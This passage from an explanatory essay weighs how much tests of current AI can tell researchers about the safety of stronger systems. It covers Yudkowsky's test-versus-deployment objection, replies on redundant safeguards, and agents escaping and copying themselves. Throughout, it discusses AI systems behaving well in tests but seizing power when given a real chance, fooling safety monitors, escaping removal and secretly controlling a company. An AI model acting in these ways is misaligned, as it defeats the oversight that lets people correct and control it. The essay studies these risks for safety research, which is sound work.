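Better tests can't fully answer a deeper objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a forum discussion of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). He argued that researchers can only study failures they survive, but their safety measures eventually have to work on systems whose failure would kill them. He imagined about two dozen differences between the two situations. For example, AIs might become smarter than any person or gain options they never had in training. In his scenario, researchers see early signs of 12 differences and deliberately recreate another six, but the last six surprise them. If a third of their solutions then fail, everyone dies.

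Another participant compared this to a satellite that engineers can test only in "test mode" and launch only in "launch mode", with different software in each. A superintelligence would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over, so its good behaviour in tests might be weak evidence of how it would behave when it had one.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that pointing out a difference between the test and the real situation isn't a strong argument by itself, and that critics have to explain which differences matter and why. He agreed that it would be foolish to assume AIs will stay harmless once they can seize power just because they were harmless before. But he thought this was frightening mainly if the AIs were already working against people. He also didn't expect machine learning to bring two dozen large changes at once.

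A further reply was that solutions can back each other up. If each of Yudkowsky's six surprises needs its own solution, and each solution has an independent two-thirds chance of working, all six work about 9% of the time. If any one of three such solutions is enough, at least one works about 96% of the time. This reply depends on the solutions failing independently, and an AI that can fool one monitor may well be able to fool similar ones.

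The objection has much less force in a dispute about early AI. Wijk and Ngo disagree about systems like an agent built on a current model, so a professional team that hunts such an agent is testing the kind of system in dispute, not a stand-in for something stronger. If the agent outlasted the team, people would still be around to learn from the result. A removal trial can therefore be good evidence about early AIs even if it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

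But this reply assumes that people could recover from an early AI's escape, which Segerie doubted. If he is right, the first clear observation of survival outside a laboratory might come too late to be useful. Cotra's route has a similar limit, because companies can study small footholds they find and remove, but they can't safely rehearse the point at which a hidden group controls the company.

Gradual progress gives researchers warning if they track the right quantity. Suppose R, the average number of copies each agent makes before removal, rises steadily from 0.7 to 1.1 over a year. Researchers counting escaped agents would see small groups die out until R passed 1, then sudden growth, whereas those measuring R in trials would have months of warning. Trends are much less useful for behaviour that nobody has thought to measure, such as the large-scale cooperation that surprised Cotra in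 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and inclinations change suddenly with scale.

People who worry about stronger systems often treat bad behaviour in current models as a warning but are not much reassured by good behaviour. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about later ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the summer's breakouts in some detail in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

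It can be reasonable to give a breakout more weight than a year without one, within limits. Suppose someone thinks a serious breakout in a given year has a 30% chance if later systems will be dangerous, and a 10% chance if they won't. A breakout then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a year without one has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The year without a breakout is much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. Anyone who treats the 2026 breakouts as a warning therefore has to accept that a year without any would have been slightly reassuring.

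People can also demand so much evidence that it arrives too late. In an earlier forum discussion, someone who doubted that language models could become dangerous said that isolated successes wouldn't change their mind. They wanted to see AIs routinely solve new problems on their own in most fields. Another participant pointed out that small successes come before large ones, so this standard would delay any change of mind.

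People who accept Yudkowsky's argument could instead look for early evidence about his guess that a third of solutions would fail. Researchers could test the safeguards that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, on the next two. If nearly all of them still worked, his guess would look too pessimistic for changes of that size. If a third failed each time, the safeguards would be hard to trust through a larger change.
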